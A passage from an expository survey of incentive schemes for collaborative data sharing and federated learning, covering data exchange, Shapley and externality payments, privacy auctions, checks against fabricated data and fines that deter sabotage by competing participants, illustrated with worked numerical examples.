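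### Exchanging data for data

Participants can also make access depend on contribution without a graded model by trading data directly. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* studies a one-for-one rule, in which each pair of participants swaps as many data points as the smaller contributor has collected. If one hospital has 600 scans and another has 1,000, each gives the other 600.

This makes a hospital's own scans much more valuable to it. If the other 99 hospitals have 1,000 scans each, every scan a hospital labels, up to its thousandth, brings in 99 more. It stops at 1,000 because the others then have nothing left to swap, and this is also the best amount for the group. The table compares the schemes for the hundred identical hospitals, at the original cost of 0.00001.

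| | Scans each | Accuracy | Payoff of each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 4,640 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| Everyone gets the full model | 46 on average | 0.857 | 0.857 on average |
| One-for-one exchange, best equilibrium | 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.920 |
| Accuracy shaping | 13,400 | 0.945 | 0.811 |

Moving from exchange to shaping raises accuracy by 0.015, which benefits patients, but leaves the hospitals worse off by 10.9 in total. The change is worthwhile only if users value accuracy at least 750 times as much as a single hospital does, or 7.5 times as much as all hundred together. This is quite possible for a model that finds tumours but not for one that recommends films.

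The weakness of exchange is that the hospitals could settle on fewer than 1,000 scans each. Any equal amount from 46 to 1,000 is an equilibrium, because no hospital gains by labelling more scans than the others have to swap. All the hospitals prefer the highest equilibrium, so a coordinator could ask for their costs and benefits, then calculate and recommend it.

Participants will answer honestly only if the coordinator can enforce its recommendation, at least by barring those who fall short. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* gives an example with two participants who each pay 1 per data point. The first needs 10 points, worth 100 to it, and the second needs 8, worth 20. If both are honest, the coordinator recommends that they collect 6 and 4, and they then swap 4 points each to reach 10 and 8. But if the first claimed to have no use for data, the coordinator would tell the second to collect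 all 8 itself. The first could then collect 5, swap them for 5 of the second's, and have its 10 points at a cost of 5 instead of 6.

One-for-one exchange counts data points, which makes sense only if they are all equally useful. Other work requires participants to exchange equal value. In *Data Exchange Markets via Utility Balancing* (2024), each participant should give the others as much benefit as it receives from them. *On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (2024) calls such an exchange reciprocal and uses the Shapley value to decide how much credit each donor deserves. These models mostly assume the data is already collected, so they address fair sharing but not the temptation to collect less.

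An exchange in which nobody shares anything is also perfectly reciprocal. Akrami and Chaudhury (2026), in *The Complexity of Fair and Stable Data Exchange*, therefore add core stability, which requires that no group of participants could all do better by leaving and exchanging data only among themselves. Sharing nothing violates this condition whenever the members of some group would all gain by sharing all their data with each other.

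They show that finding such an exchange is easy or hard depending on how the datasets fit together. Suppose a hospital receives data from two donors:

- If the datasets overlap, either one alone might give an accuracy of 0.8 and both together 0.9. A donor adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.45. If the other donor withdraws, its credit rises to 0.8.
- If the datasets complement each other, as scans and genetic tests might, each could be useless alone and the two together give 0.9. Each donor's credit is again 0.45, but if the other withdraws, it falls to zero.

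With overlapping data, a coordinator can begin with everyone sharing everything and gradually reduce what some participants give until benefits and credits balance. This works because cutting one donor's contribution never reduces another's credit. With complementary data, where participants most need one another's data, each cut can upset the balance elsewhere. Akrami and Chaudhury prove that finding even an approximate solution is then as hard as a large family of equilibrium problems with no known efficient method.

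### Withholding something that costs nothing to copy

All these schemes can deny someone a result that would take no extra resources to share. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that free access for everybody is best for society once the data exist, but argue that withholding results leads to more data and better models in the long run. That argument is strong for participants deciding whether to contribute more, but it does not apply to those who have nothing more to give.

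Suppose one of the hundred hospitals is small and sees only 200 suitable patients. Under the shaping schedule, it gets a model trained on its own 200 scans, with an accuracy of 0.50, while the others get one with an accuracy of 0.945. Under one-for-one exchange, it swaps its 200 scans for 200 from each of the others and reaches 0.905. If the server can tell a small hospital from a lazy one, withholding the full model from the small one achieves nothing, because it has no more scans to label. Hospital size is usually public, but in many other pools the server could not check how much data a member has.

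Some schemes withhold part of the result for fairness rather than to encourage contributions. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*, require that any two participants gain equally from each other's presence. Suppose one archive could train a model worth 0.8 on its own manuscripts, another could train one worth 0.6, and together they could train one worth 0.9. The larger archive gets the full model, a gain of 0.1, so the smaller archive must also gain 0.1 and gets a model worth 0.7. Filter and colleagues acknowledge that giving everyone the full value would maximise total welfare but would leave no room for fairness. However, it is unclear who benefits from the smaller archive having a worse model.

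When participants compete, the value of a more accurate model may depend on how accurate the other participants' models are. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) points out that companies serving the same customers have the most to gain from one another's data, because they make the same predictions, but that market share depends on who predicts better. A company can therefore end up with a more accurate model but fewer customers. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) likewise models companies whose profits depend on the precision of every company in the market.

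If one company's model has an accuracy of 0.9 and its rival's has 0.8, pooling their data might bring both to 0.95. This would serve customers better, but the leader would lose its advantage and would probably refuse. It might agree if the rival's copy reached only 0.85, so giving the rival a degraded model could be necessary to get any data from the leader.

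## Payments for private data

Excluding people from a result, or giving them a worse copy, is wasteful because sharing it costs nothing. An aggregator can instead pay people to contribute and let everyone use the full result. The textbook payment to each person equals the benefit their contribution brings to others.

### Paying for the benefit to others

At the best outcome for the clinic's hundred patients, each releases a reading at a precision of 0.171 and the total precision T is 17.1. If one patient adds a little more precision, the other 99 together gain 99/T², or 0.339, per unit added. Suppose the clinic pays every patient that rate. Each then raises their precision L until

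2L = 0.339 + 1/T²

The solution, L = 0.171, is the best outcome for the group. Each patient receives 0.339 × 0.171, or 0.058, and a flat levy of 0.058 per patient would fund the payments. The levy does not weaken the incentive, because patients owe it regardless of what they release. The payment and levy cancel out, and each patient's total cost falls from 0.273 to 0.088.

Payments work better than a floor when patients differ in how much they mind disclosure. The bus driver who minds it a hundred times as much would release at about 0.0017, as a planner would want, and the clinic would not need to know who the driver is. The rate also doesn't have to be exact. If patients mind disclosure twice as much as the clinic thinks, a rate of 0.339 per unit still gives a variance of 0.114, compared with 0.342 without payments and 0.074 at the new optimum.

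The levy gives patients a reason to leave the scheme. A patient who refuses both the payment and the levy can still look up the average, and has a total cost of 0.059 instead of 0.088. If the remaining patients reset the rate to match the benefit they bring one another, members keep leaving, because each does better outside the group at every size, though only slightly in a group of two.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2015) prove in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* that when a result is public, no system of payments and levies can guarantee all three of the best outcome, a balanced budget and voluntary participation in every case. They trace the problem to free-riding, since every patient prefers a scheme to none but would most like to stay out while the others take part.

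In one counterexample, a central company's security protects all the others. Suppose a supplier has nine customers, only the supplier spends on security, and each company's expected loss is 1 divided by that spending. On its own, the supplier would spend 1. The best amount for the ten companies together is 3.16, and the supplier would need at least 1.48 from the others to agree to it. But if one customer left, the supplier would still spend 3, and that customer's expected loss would rise by only 0.017. The nine customers will therefore pay at most 0.15 in total, which is less than the supplier needs.

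If the clinic gave its average only to patients who joined the scheme, a patient who refused would have only their own reading and would bear a cost of 1. Patients would then accept a levy much larger than 0.058. If the average is public, the clinic needs compulsion, such as a tax, or another benefit that it can withhold. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013) assumes one or the other, with the examples of a government that makes participation a condition of doing business with it and a product discount for those who join.

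### Auctions that buy privacy

A buyer with outside money, such as a research grant, does not need a levy. In *Selling Privacy at Auction*, Ghosh and Roth (2010) imagine an analyst who wants to know how many people in a hospital's database have an embarrassing condition. The hospital already has the true answers, so patients cannot lie about them. But they can exaggerate their cost of disclosure, which is v × ε, where v is how much the patient values privacy.

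The accuracy the analyst wants determines how many people must be paid. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and the estimate has to be within 25 of the true count at least two times in three. Ghosh and Roth prove that at least 9,900 patients must have a privacy loss of 0.01 or more. If more than 100 patients had a smaller loss, at least 50 of them would have the same answer. Changing those 50 answers would move the true count by 50, but it would change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The estimate would still be within 25 of the old count more than 40% of the time, so it would miss the new count more than the allowed one time in three.

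In general, estimating a count among n people to within αn/4 requires a privacy loss of at least 1/(αn) from at least (1 − α)n of them. Buying exactly that much privacy loss is enough for an error of about 1.6αn, or 160 in this example. The analyst counts the "yes" answers among the 9,900, adds 50 as a guess for the other 100, and adds random noise. Paying only a random sample would not avoid the requirement, because everyone who might be picked bears some of the privacy loss.

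The analyst buys data from nearly everyone, leaving out the few who ask the most. Each seller receives the same price, equal to the lowest price asked by anyone left out. A seller who overstates their cost can lose the sale but cannot raise the price they receive, so sellers do best by reporting their true costs.

High accuracy can be very expensive under this rule. Suppose 99 of the hundred patients value privacy at 1 per unit of epsilon and the bus driver values it at 100.

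| Patients paid | Privacy loss of each | Price | Total bill | Error bound, in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 9,900 | 1.6 |

In the second row, only the driver is left out, so the driver's valuation sets everyone else's price. Halving the error multiplies the total payment by about 200.

Ghosh and Roth also design an auction for an analyst with a fixed budget. It buys data from as many people as it can compensate with an equal split of the money. Each extra seller reduces the noise that hides the others, so the others need more compensation too. If all hundred patients had a valuation of 1, a budget of 10 would buy data from 90 of them at 0.1 each, and the error bound would be 16 patients. Among schemes that give people reason to report their valuations honestly, pay every seller the same price and buy the same privacy loss from each, none is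 more accurate.

When sellers' data differ in quality, the lowest price may not be the best value. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) ranks sellers by price per unit of Fisher information, which for an average is the inverse of the variance. A patient asking $2 for an unaltered reading with a variance of 400 charges $800 per unit, while one asking $1 for a reading blurred to a variance of 1,000 charges $1,000 and is the worse buy. The scheme makes it worthwhile for sellers to bid honestly when the buyer already knows the quality of each seller's data. Marketplaces such as the one in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* also have to allow for sellers who collect their own data and could invent it.

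### When the price reveals the data

These auctions assume that people don't mind others learning their price. But if a patient visits an oncologist and then asks ten times as much for their records, the higher price is a clue to their diagnosis. Ghosh and Roth prove that if an auction must also keep people's valuations private and compensate them for any loss of privacy, no finite payment can buy a better estimate than guessing that half of them have the trait being counted.

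The proof starts from the fact that any better estimate needs a combined privacy loss of at least ln(4/3), about 0.29, across all patients. If every patient valued privacy at $1 million per unit of epsilon, the analyst would have to pay at least $288,000. The total bill is one of the outputs that must satisfy differential privacy, so a bill that is impossible for one set of patients must be impossible for any other set. The bill could therefore never be below $288,000, even for patients who would each sell for a dollar. Since valuations could always be higher than $1 million, the same argument rules out every finite bill.

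The proof would not apply if valuations were capped, but Ghosh and Roth point out that people whose valuations exceed the cap would not take part, causing the bias in the estimate that the auction was meant to prevent.

Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, ruled out other ways around the result by extending it to looser forms of differential privacy and to cases where outsiders see only the estimate and none of the payments. If payments are secret, the analyst could ask people for their valuations and compensate them accordingly, but everyone would gain by exaggerating. They also note that the original auction's honesty guarantee needs epsilon to be each person's exact privacy loss, when it is really an upper limit.

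One scheme is designed for conditions such as HIV, where people who have the condition usually mind disclosure more than people who don't. It assumes that people care about their price leaking only because it might reveal the condition. In effect, the scheme offers everyone an equal share of the budget and counts anyone who refuses as not having the condition. Someone with HIV who refuses is therefore counted the same way as someone without it, and loses no privacy.

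Suppose the analyst has $10,000 to pay 1,000 people, or $10 each, and sets ε at 0.1. Anyone who values their privacy at up to $50 per unit of ε accepts the $10. If 30 people value theirs more highly, the estimate can be off by up to 30, plus random noise on the order of 10. Refusals can only cause an undercount, which could be serious for a rare condition, since those 30 may be most of the people who have it.

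Other researchers assume that the analyst knows more in advance. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012), by Fleischer and Lyu, assumes that everybody knows how valuations are distributed among people with the condition and among people without it. Nissim and colleagues object that such schemes fail if the analyst gets those distributions wrong. A scheme by Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth avoids that assumption but does not fully compensate people with very high valuations.

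### Menus of privacy levels and payments

A buyer can also publish a menu of contracts, each combining a level of privacy with a payment, and let people choose. *REAP* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2017) presents such a menu for crowdsensing, in which an organisation collects readings from people's phones, for example on traffic or exercise. People don't trust the organisation, so they add noise to their readings before sending them, and each contract specifies an epsilon and a payment.

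Suppose the clinic has a budget of 100 for its hundred patients. Half of them value a unit of epsilon at 1 and half at 2. Their formulas give these contracts:

| | Clinic knows who minds more | Clinic cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who mind less | ε = 0.77, paid 0.77 | ε = 0.65, paid 1.10 |
| Patients who mind more | ε = 0.61, paid 1.23 | ε = 0.45, paid 0.90 |
| Error from the noise | 1 | 1.30 |

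When the clinic knows each patient's privacy cost, it pays them exactly that amount. When it does not, patients who mind sharing their data less could profit by choosing the contract meant for those who mind more. To stop them, the clinic has to offer them an equal profit, 0.45 each, in their own contract. It also buys less data through the other contract to make it less tempting. As a result, the error is 30% larger for the same money.

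Zhang and colleagues simulated 200 users with up to 20 levels of concern about privacy. Each did best with the contract designed for them. The error shrank as the budget grew from 500 to 1,000, but increased with the number of levels. The simulated users maximised the same payoff as in the theory, so the simulation checks the mathematics and not how people would respond. The scheme also needs a trusted app on each phone to ensure that people add only the agreed noise.

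The same team's *LEPA* (2017) tries to keep people from dropping out of a service that needs continual data, such as a traffic map. It runs a repeated auction and gives everyone the same epsilon instead of offering a menu. An ordinary auction keeps choosing the cheapest users, and the others leave because the app drains their batteries and pays them nothing. LEPA gives users higher priority the longer they go without being chosen.

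Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 users and assumed that anyone not chosen for 20 rounds in a row would leave. After 100 rounds, fewer than half remained under the ordinary auction, while almost all remained under LEPA. LEPA also cost less than a rule that guaranteed everyone a turn at least once every five rounds. The researchers did not plot LEPA's total cost against that of the ordinary auction, so their plots do not show the cost of keeping users.

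Their simulations also showed that a moderate epsilon was cheapest. With a small epsilon the organisation needs many users for each task, and with a large one it has to pay each user a lot.

### Payment schemes for federated learning

Auctions in which participants bid to sell their model updates are the most common kind in federated learning, according to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*. Participants can also pay one another. In August 2026, Alkarmi and colleagues compared two schemes of this kind for a model that only members receive:

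- Under Shapley payments, each participant's total benefit, counting the model and any money, equals its Shapley value.
- The Externality mechanism reimburses each participant for its data costs and charges it for the benefit it gets from the pool. Everyone proposes how much data each member should supply and at what price, and the rules stop participants from influencing the prices they face themselves.

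Suppose three identical hospitals train a model whose accuracy is 1 − 1/(S + 1), where S is their total number of scans in thousands, and labelling a thousand scans costs 0.03.

| | Thousands of scans each | Accuracy | Payoff of each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 4.8 | 0.827 | 0.684 |
| Shared model, no payments | 1.6 on average | 0.827 | 0.779 on average |
| Externality mechanism | 3.0 | 0.900 | 0.810 |
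| Shapley payments | 5.9 | 0.947 | 0.770 |

The Externality mechanism gives the hospitals their best outcome. Shapley payments lead them to label almost twice as many scans, because the payments reward a hospital for what its data would add to smaller groups of hospitals, where data are scarcer. The hospitals end up slightly worse off than if they had free-ridden, although patients would get a more accurate model. No money changes hands at either equilibrium, since the hospitals are identical, but the payments they would make or receive if they deviated keep them there.

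Alkarmi and colleagues did not examine whether participants would report their costs honestly. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) shows that prices based on the Shapley value do not ensure honest reporting in a data market. The Myerson payment, a standard auction rule, ensures it at the lowest cost to the buyer. But if buyers also have private information, the gap between the market's outcome and the best possible one can be arbitrarily large. The table below adds the pivotal mechanism, a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction rule, which Naghizadeh and Liu studied for public results. It pays or charges each participant according to how that participant's presence changes the others' costs.

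| | Best total outcome | Balanced budget | Participation worthwhile | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal (VCG) | Yes | Can run a deficit if the result is public | Yes | Yes |
| Externality | Yes | Yes | Yes for a members-only model if nobody's data harm others, not always if the result is public | Not examined |
| Shapley | No, too much data | Yes | Yes if participants are alike, not always otherwise | No |

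Differences in the participants' data weaken the case for Shapley payments. The Externality mechanism still gives the best total outcome and leaves everyone better off than training alone, provided that no one's data harm anyone else. But it is no longer fair. In one example with three participants, one received 80% of its Shapley value and another received 139%.

If a participant's data harm the others on balance, the Externality mechanism charges the participant for this, so the participant is better off staying out. Shapley payments can keep a mildly harmful participant in the pool because they compensate it for harm that the others' data do to its own model.

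Alkarmi and colleagues also trained a model on handwritten digits with three participants. When data cost little, all three joined under both schemes. At ten times the cost, some would have been better off leaving under Shapley payments. Those payments produced slightly higher accuracy but a lower combined payoff for the participants.

A token scheme can create similar incentives without money. In Pagoti, Sinha and Sural (2025), *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning*, participants earn more tokens the less noise they add to their updates, and spend them on the latest version of the model. The server sets the number of tokens required so that participants who add more than a target amount of noise cannot keep getting the model and eventually have to leave. Adding less noise than the target brings no extra benefit, so everyone who stays picks the target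 level. The scheme combines a minimum standard with an excludable result, and the server can set it up without knowing how much each participant values privacy.

Participants stay only while each round improves the model enough to outweigh their loss of privacy, and the improvements shrink over time. In tests on handwritten digits with three participants, all three stayed to the end of training when the target epsilon was 15. They left at round 42 when it was 17, and after round 10 when it was 25. With ten participants and a target of 20, training collapsed at round 28, but it finished when two groups of five took turns, because each group then saw two rounds of improvement at a time.

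These results show that the scheme can hold a group together, but not that it protects privacy well. At ε = 15, one person's data can make an output about 3.3 million times as likely, and this privacy loss recurs in every round. Pagoti and colleagues chose their own formulas for the model's value and the privacy cost, and assumed that participants report their noise honestly.

### Objections to paying

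Chessa and colleagues left money out of their model because few markets for personal data had paid people directly and few people in the survey they reviewed would accept money for their data. They called the evidence sparse, and a single survey cannot show whether people object to being paid or to disclosing their data. Low market prices do not answer that question either, because data externalities can depress them.

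Another objection is that payment may crowd out generosity. The social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would do this, because people who gave out of concern for others would come to see giving as a sale. In the estimation game, patients who cared a tenth as much about each other patient as about themselves released their data at a precision of 0.082 without payment. If being paid destroyed that concern entirely, the clinic would have to pay at least 0.15 per unit of precision, or 44% of the full rate, to get the same accuracy, and a smaller payment would make the estimate less accurate than no payment. The full rate would still produce the best outcome because it doesn't rely on generosity.

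If patients kept their concern for one another, the full rate would raise their precision to 0.185, slightly above the best level of 0.171. Overpaying therefore does little harm, but a token payment is risky.

The objection about poverty is harder to answer with a better rate. The textbook payment is optimal only if money is worth the same to everyone. Suppose it is worth twice as much to half of the clinic's patients because they are poor. At 0.339 per unit, the poorer patients release their readings at a precision of 0.34 and the others at 0.17, so the poorer patients lose four times as much privacy. They also supply two-thirds of the total precision. If their readings averaged 55 and the other patients' averaged 45, the clinic would publish about 51.7 instead of 50, the average across all patients.

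Both groups would still be much better off with payments than without, even after a levy to fund them, with a total cost of 0.097 each instead of 0.273. The objection is therefore about fairness, since poorer people would give up more privacy to produce a result that everyone uses. The gap depends on the scheme. Under a REAP-style menu, people who ask the least sell the most data, and many of them may ask little because they need the money. Ghosh and Roth's auction spreads the loss more evenly because it buys the same amount of privacy from nearly everyone at the same price.

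## Checking that contributed data are real

The schedule that gives a hospital a better model in return for 13,400 labelled scans would give it the same model if the labels were made up. Minimum contributions, one-for-one exchanges and payments per data point share this weakness, because the aggregator rewards the quantity of data it receives and inventing data takes almost no effort.

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, study invented data in the simplest case, where participants want to know an average. Each can draw samples from the same bell-shaped distribution, whose variance σ² everyone knows and whose average nobody knows. Each sample costs c, and each participant wants to minimise the squared error of its estimate plus its own collection costs. A participant working alone with n samples bears a cost of

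σ²/n + cn

which is lowest when n is σ/√c. With a variance of 1 and a cost of 0.0001 per sample, that is 100 samples.

| 100 participants | Samples in total | Squared error of each estimate | Total cost for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10,000 | 0.010 | 2.00 |
| Everyone shares freely | 100 | 0.010 | 1.01 |
| Best for the group | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

As with the hospitals' shared model, free sharing gives an estimate no better than one participant could make alone. The best arrangement requires only ten samples from each participant.

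### Why counting samples fails

The aggregator could send the others' data only to participants who submit at least ten samples. Chen and colleagues show that this rule achieves the best outcome if participants cannot falsify data, perhaps because regulation prevents it. If participants can falsify data, one of them can invent ten numbers, receive 990 real samples and leave the invented numbers out of its own calculation. Its cost falls from 0.0020 to 0.0010, and everybody else unknowingly averages the invented numbers with the real ones.

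Testing the numbers for plausibility can miss many fabricated contributions. Suppose the aggregator compares each participant's average with the average of the other 990 samples. For an honest participant, the two typically differ by about 0.32. If the aggregator rejects anyone who differs by more than twice that, it wrongly rejects about 5% of honest participants. If a lazy participant collected one real sample and scattered nine invented ones around it, the test would catch the fabrication only 54% of the time.

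Privacy protection makes the test weaker. If honest participants add local noise with a variance of 9 to every sample, their averages typically differ from the rest by about 1. The aggregator then has to loosen its limit to keep rejecting only 5% of honest participants, and it catches 16% of lazy participants who imitate the noise. If cryptography reveals only the combined contributions, the server cannot test individual ones. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, make the general point that strong privacy protection limits what anyone can inspect or audit, and so may hide harmful manipulation.

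### Comparing each participant with the others

Chen and colleagues replace the pass-or-fail test with a gradual penalty. The aggregator gives a participant worse data the more its submission disagrees with the others'. With the numbers above, their scheme works as follows:

1. The aggregator publishes the rules and asks each participant to collect ten samples and submit them unaltered.
2. For each participant, it picks ten samples at random from the 990 that the others submitted, to serve as a reference.
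3. It takes the difference between the participant's average and the reference average, squares it and multiplies it by a constant, which comes to about 10.9 here.
4. It sends the participant the ten reference samples untouched. It adds random noise to each of the other 980 before sending them, using the figure from step 3 as the variance of the noise, and tells the participant what that figure was.
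5. The participant averages its own samples, the reference samples and the noisy ones, giving the noisy ones less weight.

The table shows one participant's options when the other 99 follow the rules. The error is the worst case over all possible values of the true average, because a participant who happened to guess the right value could do well without any data.

| Real samples collected | Collection cost | Squared error | Total cost |
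|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0029 | 0.0039 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.0044 |

If a participant invents all its data, they may be so far from the truth that the 980 samples come back with too much noise to be useful. The participant then has only the ten reference samples and would do better to work alone, at a cost of 0.02. A participant who collects one sample instead of ten saves 0.0009 but loses 0.0071 in accuracy. Chen and colleagues choose the constant so that a participant's total cost is lowest when it collects exactly ten samples.

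Two other ways to cheat also fail. A participant could alter its real samples before submitting them, but it does not know the reference average, and its own average is its best guess. Altering the samples would probably move their average further from the reference. It could also collect less data and try to compensate by analysing the returned data more cleverly, but Chen and colleagues prove that no method of analysis has a smaller worst-case error than the weighted average they recommend.

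The group's total cost is provably at most twice the minimum. In the example it is 0.39, while the minimum is 0.20 and free sharing gives 1.01. Under accuracy shaping, the threat of a worse model was enough, so the server never had to carry it out. Here the aggregator degrades everybody's data, because honest samples also differ by chance. Even when nobody cheats, it adds noise with an average variance of about 2.2, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.39 and 0.20. For groups of up to four, the scheme just pools the data, since free-riding in groups that small raises the total cost by at most 25%.

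Most of the loss disappears if participants have to use the estimate the aggregator gives them, as when a server installs a trained model directly on their devices. Chen and colleagues designed a version for this case that comes as close to the minimum as the designer likes. This version stops working if participants can access the returned data and analyse them in their own way.

Honest collection is a contributor's best response only when the others also collect honestly. The marketplace in *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* has the same limit, because it needs real data from others to check a submission against.

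The scheme also assumes that participants know nothing about the answer beforehand. Someone who already knew the true average to within about 0.3 could submit ten made-up numbers centred on their estimate and agree with the reference as closely as an honest participant with ten samples. A clinic that publishes this average every year gives its participants that knowledge. If they all submitted numbers based on last year's figure, they would agree with one another, and the clinic would not notice if the true average had changed.

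### Participants with different costs or abilities

In the example, everyone pays the same for a sample. *Data Sharing for Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where participants estimate several averages at once, with different costs for each. Some participants cannot sample certain quantities at all. For example, a local hospital may never see certain diseases.

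Dividing the work is then a problem even if everybody is honest. If one participant can collect data slightly more cheaply than the rest, total cost is lowest when that participant collects all 1,000 samples. Its own cost would then be about 0.10, five times what it would be working alone, so it would leave. Clinton and colleagues therefore consider only divisions that leave nobody worse off than working alone. They then adjust the chosen division so that the aggregator has enough data from other participants to check each submission, and degrade the returned data in much the same way as before.

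If sharing is worthwhile for each quantity taken separately, every participant's cost is at most eight times what it would be if everyone followed the plan, which is a weaker guarantee than a factor of two. Without that condition, the group's cost can exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of participants, and Clinton and colleagues prove that no scheme can avoid this in the worst case.

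Contributed data are difficult to check when only one participant can collect them, so the data that others most need from a pool may be the hardest to check. Suppose all hundred hospitals want to know two averages, X and Y, but one hospital can measure only X and the other 99 can measure only Y. The group would like 1,000 samples of X, but the hospital that measures X gains from only the first 100. Nobody else has X data to compare with its own, so the aggregator cannot tell 1,000 real samples from 100 real ones and 900 invented ones. The group's cost of estimating X is then at least 1.01 instead of 0.20. Threatening to withhold Y from the hospital does not help, because the aggregator would not know when to do it.

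### Paying for agreement

The marketplace study applies the same idea to payments. Buyers pay a broker for data, and the broker pays contributors to collect them. The broker relies on the two contributors with the lowest costs and reduces their payments in proportion to the squared difference between their averages. Buyers also pay less when the averages differ, so the broker's income always equals what it pays out.

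The contributor with the lowest costs collects all the samples except one, and the other contributor collects that one as a check. A single contributor could invent all the data, so some check is needed, and this arrangement is nearly the most profitable possible. But it exposes an honest contributor to a large financial risk. Suppose the broker needs 1,000 samples at a cost of 0.0001 each, so that collecting 999 costs about 0.10. To make the last few worth collecting, the payment formula has to deduct 99.8 times the squared difference between the contributor's average and the check sample. Chance alone makes the two differ by about 1. The broker adds a fixed amount that cancels the deduction on average, but about one time in twenty an honest contributor would still owe more than 280, before counting its share of the profit.

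If the two contributors collected 500 samples each, that loss would fall to about 0.28 by the same formula. When the second contributor's costs are 10% higher than the first's, the even split raises the total collection cost by only 0.005. The single check sample is optimal only for contributors who do not mind risk.

*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapts comparison to trained models, where there are no samples to average. Participants decide how much effort to spend on balancing their data across categories, for example by collecting more images of rare objects. The server tests each participant's model on its own reference data and compares the result with that of another participant chosen at random. The smaller the gap, the higher the payment. Random pairing makes it harder for participants to coordinate their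 lies.

In tests on four standard image collections, a participant who put in more or less effort than the calculated best amount earned less when the others' effort stayed the same. The researchers set the costs and payments with their own formulas, so the tests do not show how real organisations would respond. The payment formula uses a theoretical limit on the gap, and this limit grows as either participant's data become less balanced. A server that paid by the measured gap would also reward two equally bad models. The scheme needs reference data that the server trusts, and many servers have none.

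### Competitors who gain from others' errors

A free-rider does not mind if the others get a good result, but a competitor may mind, because helping a rival can reduce its own profits. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) analyses this dilemma. A competitor could respond by joining the pool and sending bad data.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models participants who each send a server the average of their own data. The server returns the average of all the messages. A participant's reward is the others' average squared error minus λ times its own squared error, where λ measures how much the participant cares about its own accuracy.

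If one of N participants adds random noise with variance α² to its message, the squared error of anyone who relies on the server's average rises by α²/N². The participant knows its own noise and can subtract it from the result, so its own accuracy doesn't suffer. More noise is therefore always better for it, however much it cares about accuracy. The others can reduce the harm by giving more weight to their own data, but more noise still hurts them as long as they use the server's average at all. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which everyone's distortion is finite.

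In practice, fear of exposure may limit how much noise participants add. Suppose each participant's own average has a variance of 1, and nobody dares to add noise with a standard deviation above 3. At equilibrium, all hundred participants add that much. Each then has a squared error of 0.092, which is nine times what it would be if everyone were honest but much less than the 1 it would have using only its own data.

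The proposed remedy is a fine. Each participant pays C times the squared distance between its message and the average message, and the server divides the money among the others. Adding noise then increases a participant's net fine by more than it gains from the others' errors, provided that

C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1)

C must exceed 1/3 for three participants and about 0.0001 for a hundred. The fine can be tiny in a large pool because one participant can do little damage. If everyone is honest, the fines cancel out on average, so participants who care enough about their own accuracy still gain by joining.

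Dorner and colleagues also simulated training two models over many rounds. One learned to recognise handwritten characters from FeMNIST, a collection of about 818,000 images by 3,597 writers, with each writer as a participant. The other learned to judge the sentiment of Twitter messages. In each of 10,650 rounds, three randomly chosen participants sent updates based on their own data. The researchers had a third of the participants add noise to their updates, and varied the amount. Participants gained from any increase in the final model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lost whatever they were fined, so only the fines discouraged them from sabotaging the model.

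Without fines, adding noise paid. With large enough fines, participants did best with almost no noise on both datasets.

| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when everyone is honest | 86% | 68% |
| Increase in loss from adding noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Fines that 90% of honest participants stayed below, at the highest rate shown | 0.006 | 0.034 |

Fines on honest participants were small on FeMNIST, and a quarter of the rate in the table was enough to deter noise at level 9. The fines were more of a concern on Twitter, where an unlucky honest participant could pay more than 40% of what a saboteur stood to gain. Replacing the average with the median reduced the harm from a given amount of noise, but it did not remove the incentive to sabotage, because participants could do as much damage as before by adding more noise. Fines based on the distance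 from the median removed that incentive.

The simulated attackers only added random noise, so the results are weak evidence about carefully aimed changes. Random noise in an update could also come from hiding some data points or from differential privacy, as Dorner and colleagues point out. A hospital that adds noise to protect its patients would therefore pay the same fine as a rival that adds it to spoil the model.

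### Gaming the score

When rewards depend on a score, participants have a reason to improve the score instead of the data. Kim and colleagues study federated learning systems in which payments, rankings or access depend on such scores. Their central distinction is between the score and the model's real value to its users. The two can differ because the server tests the model on a limited set of cases, some of which may be public.

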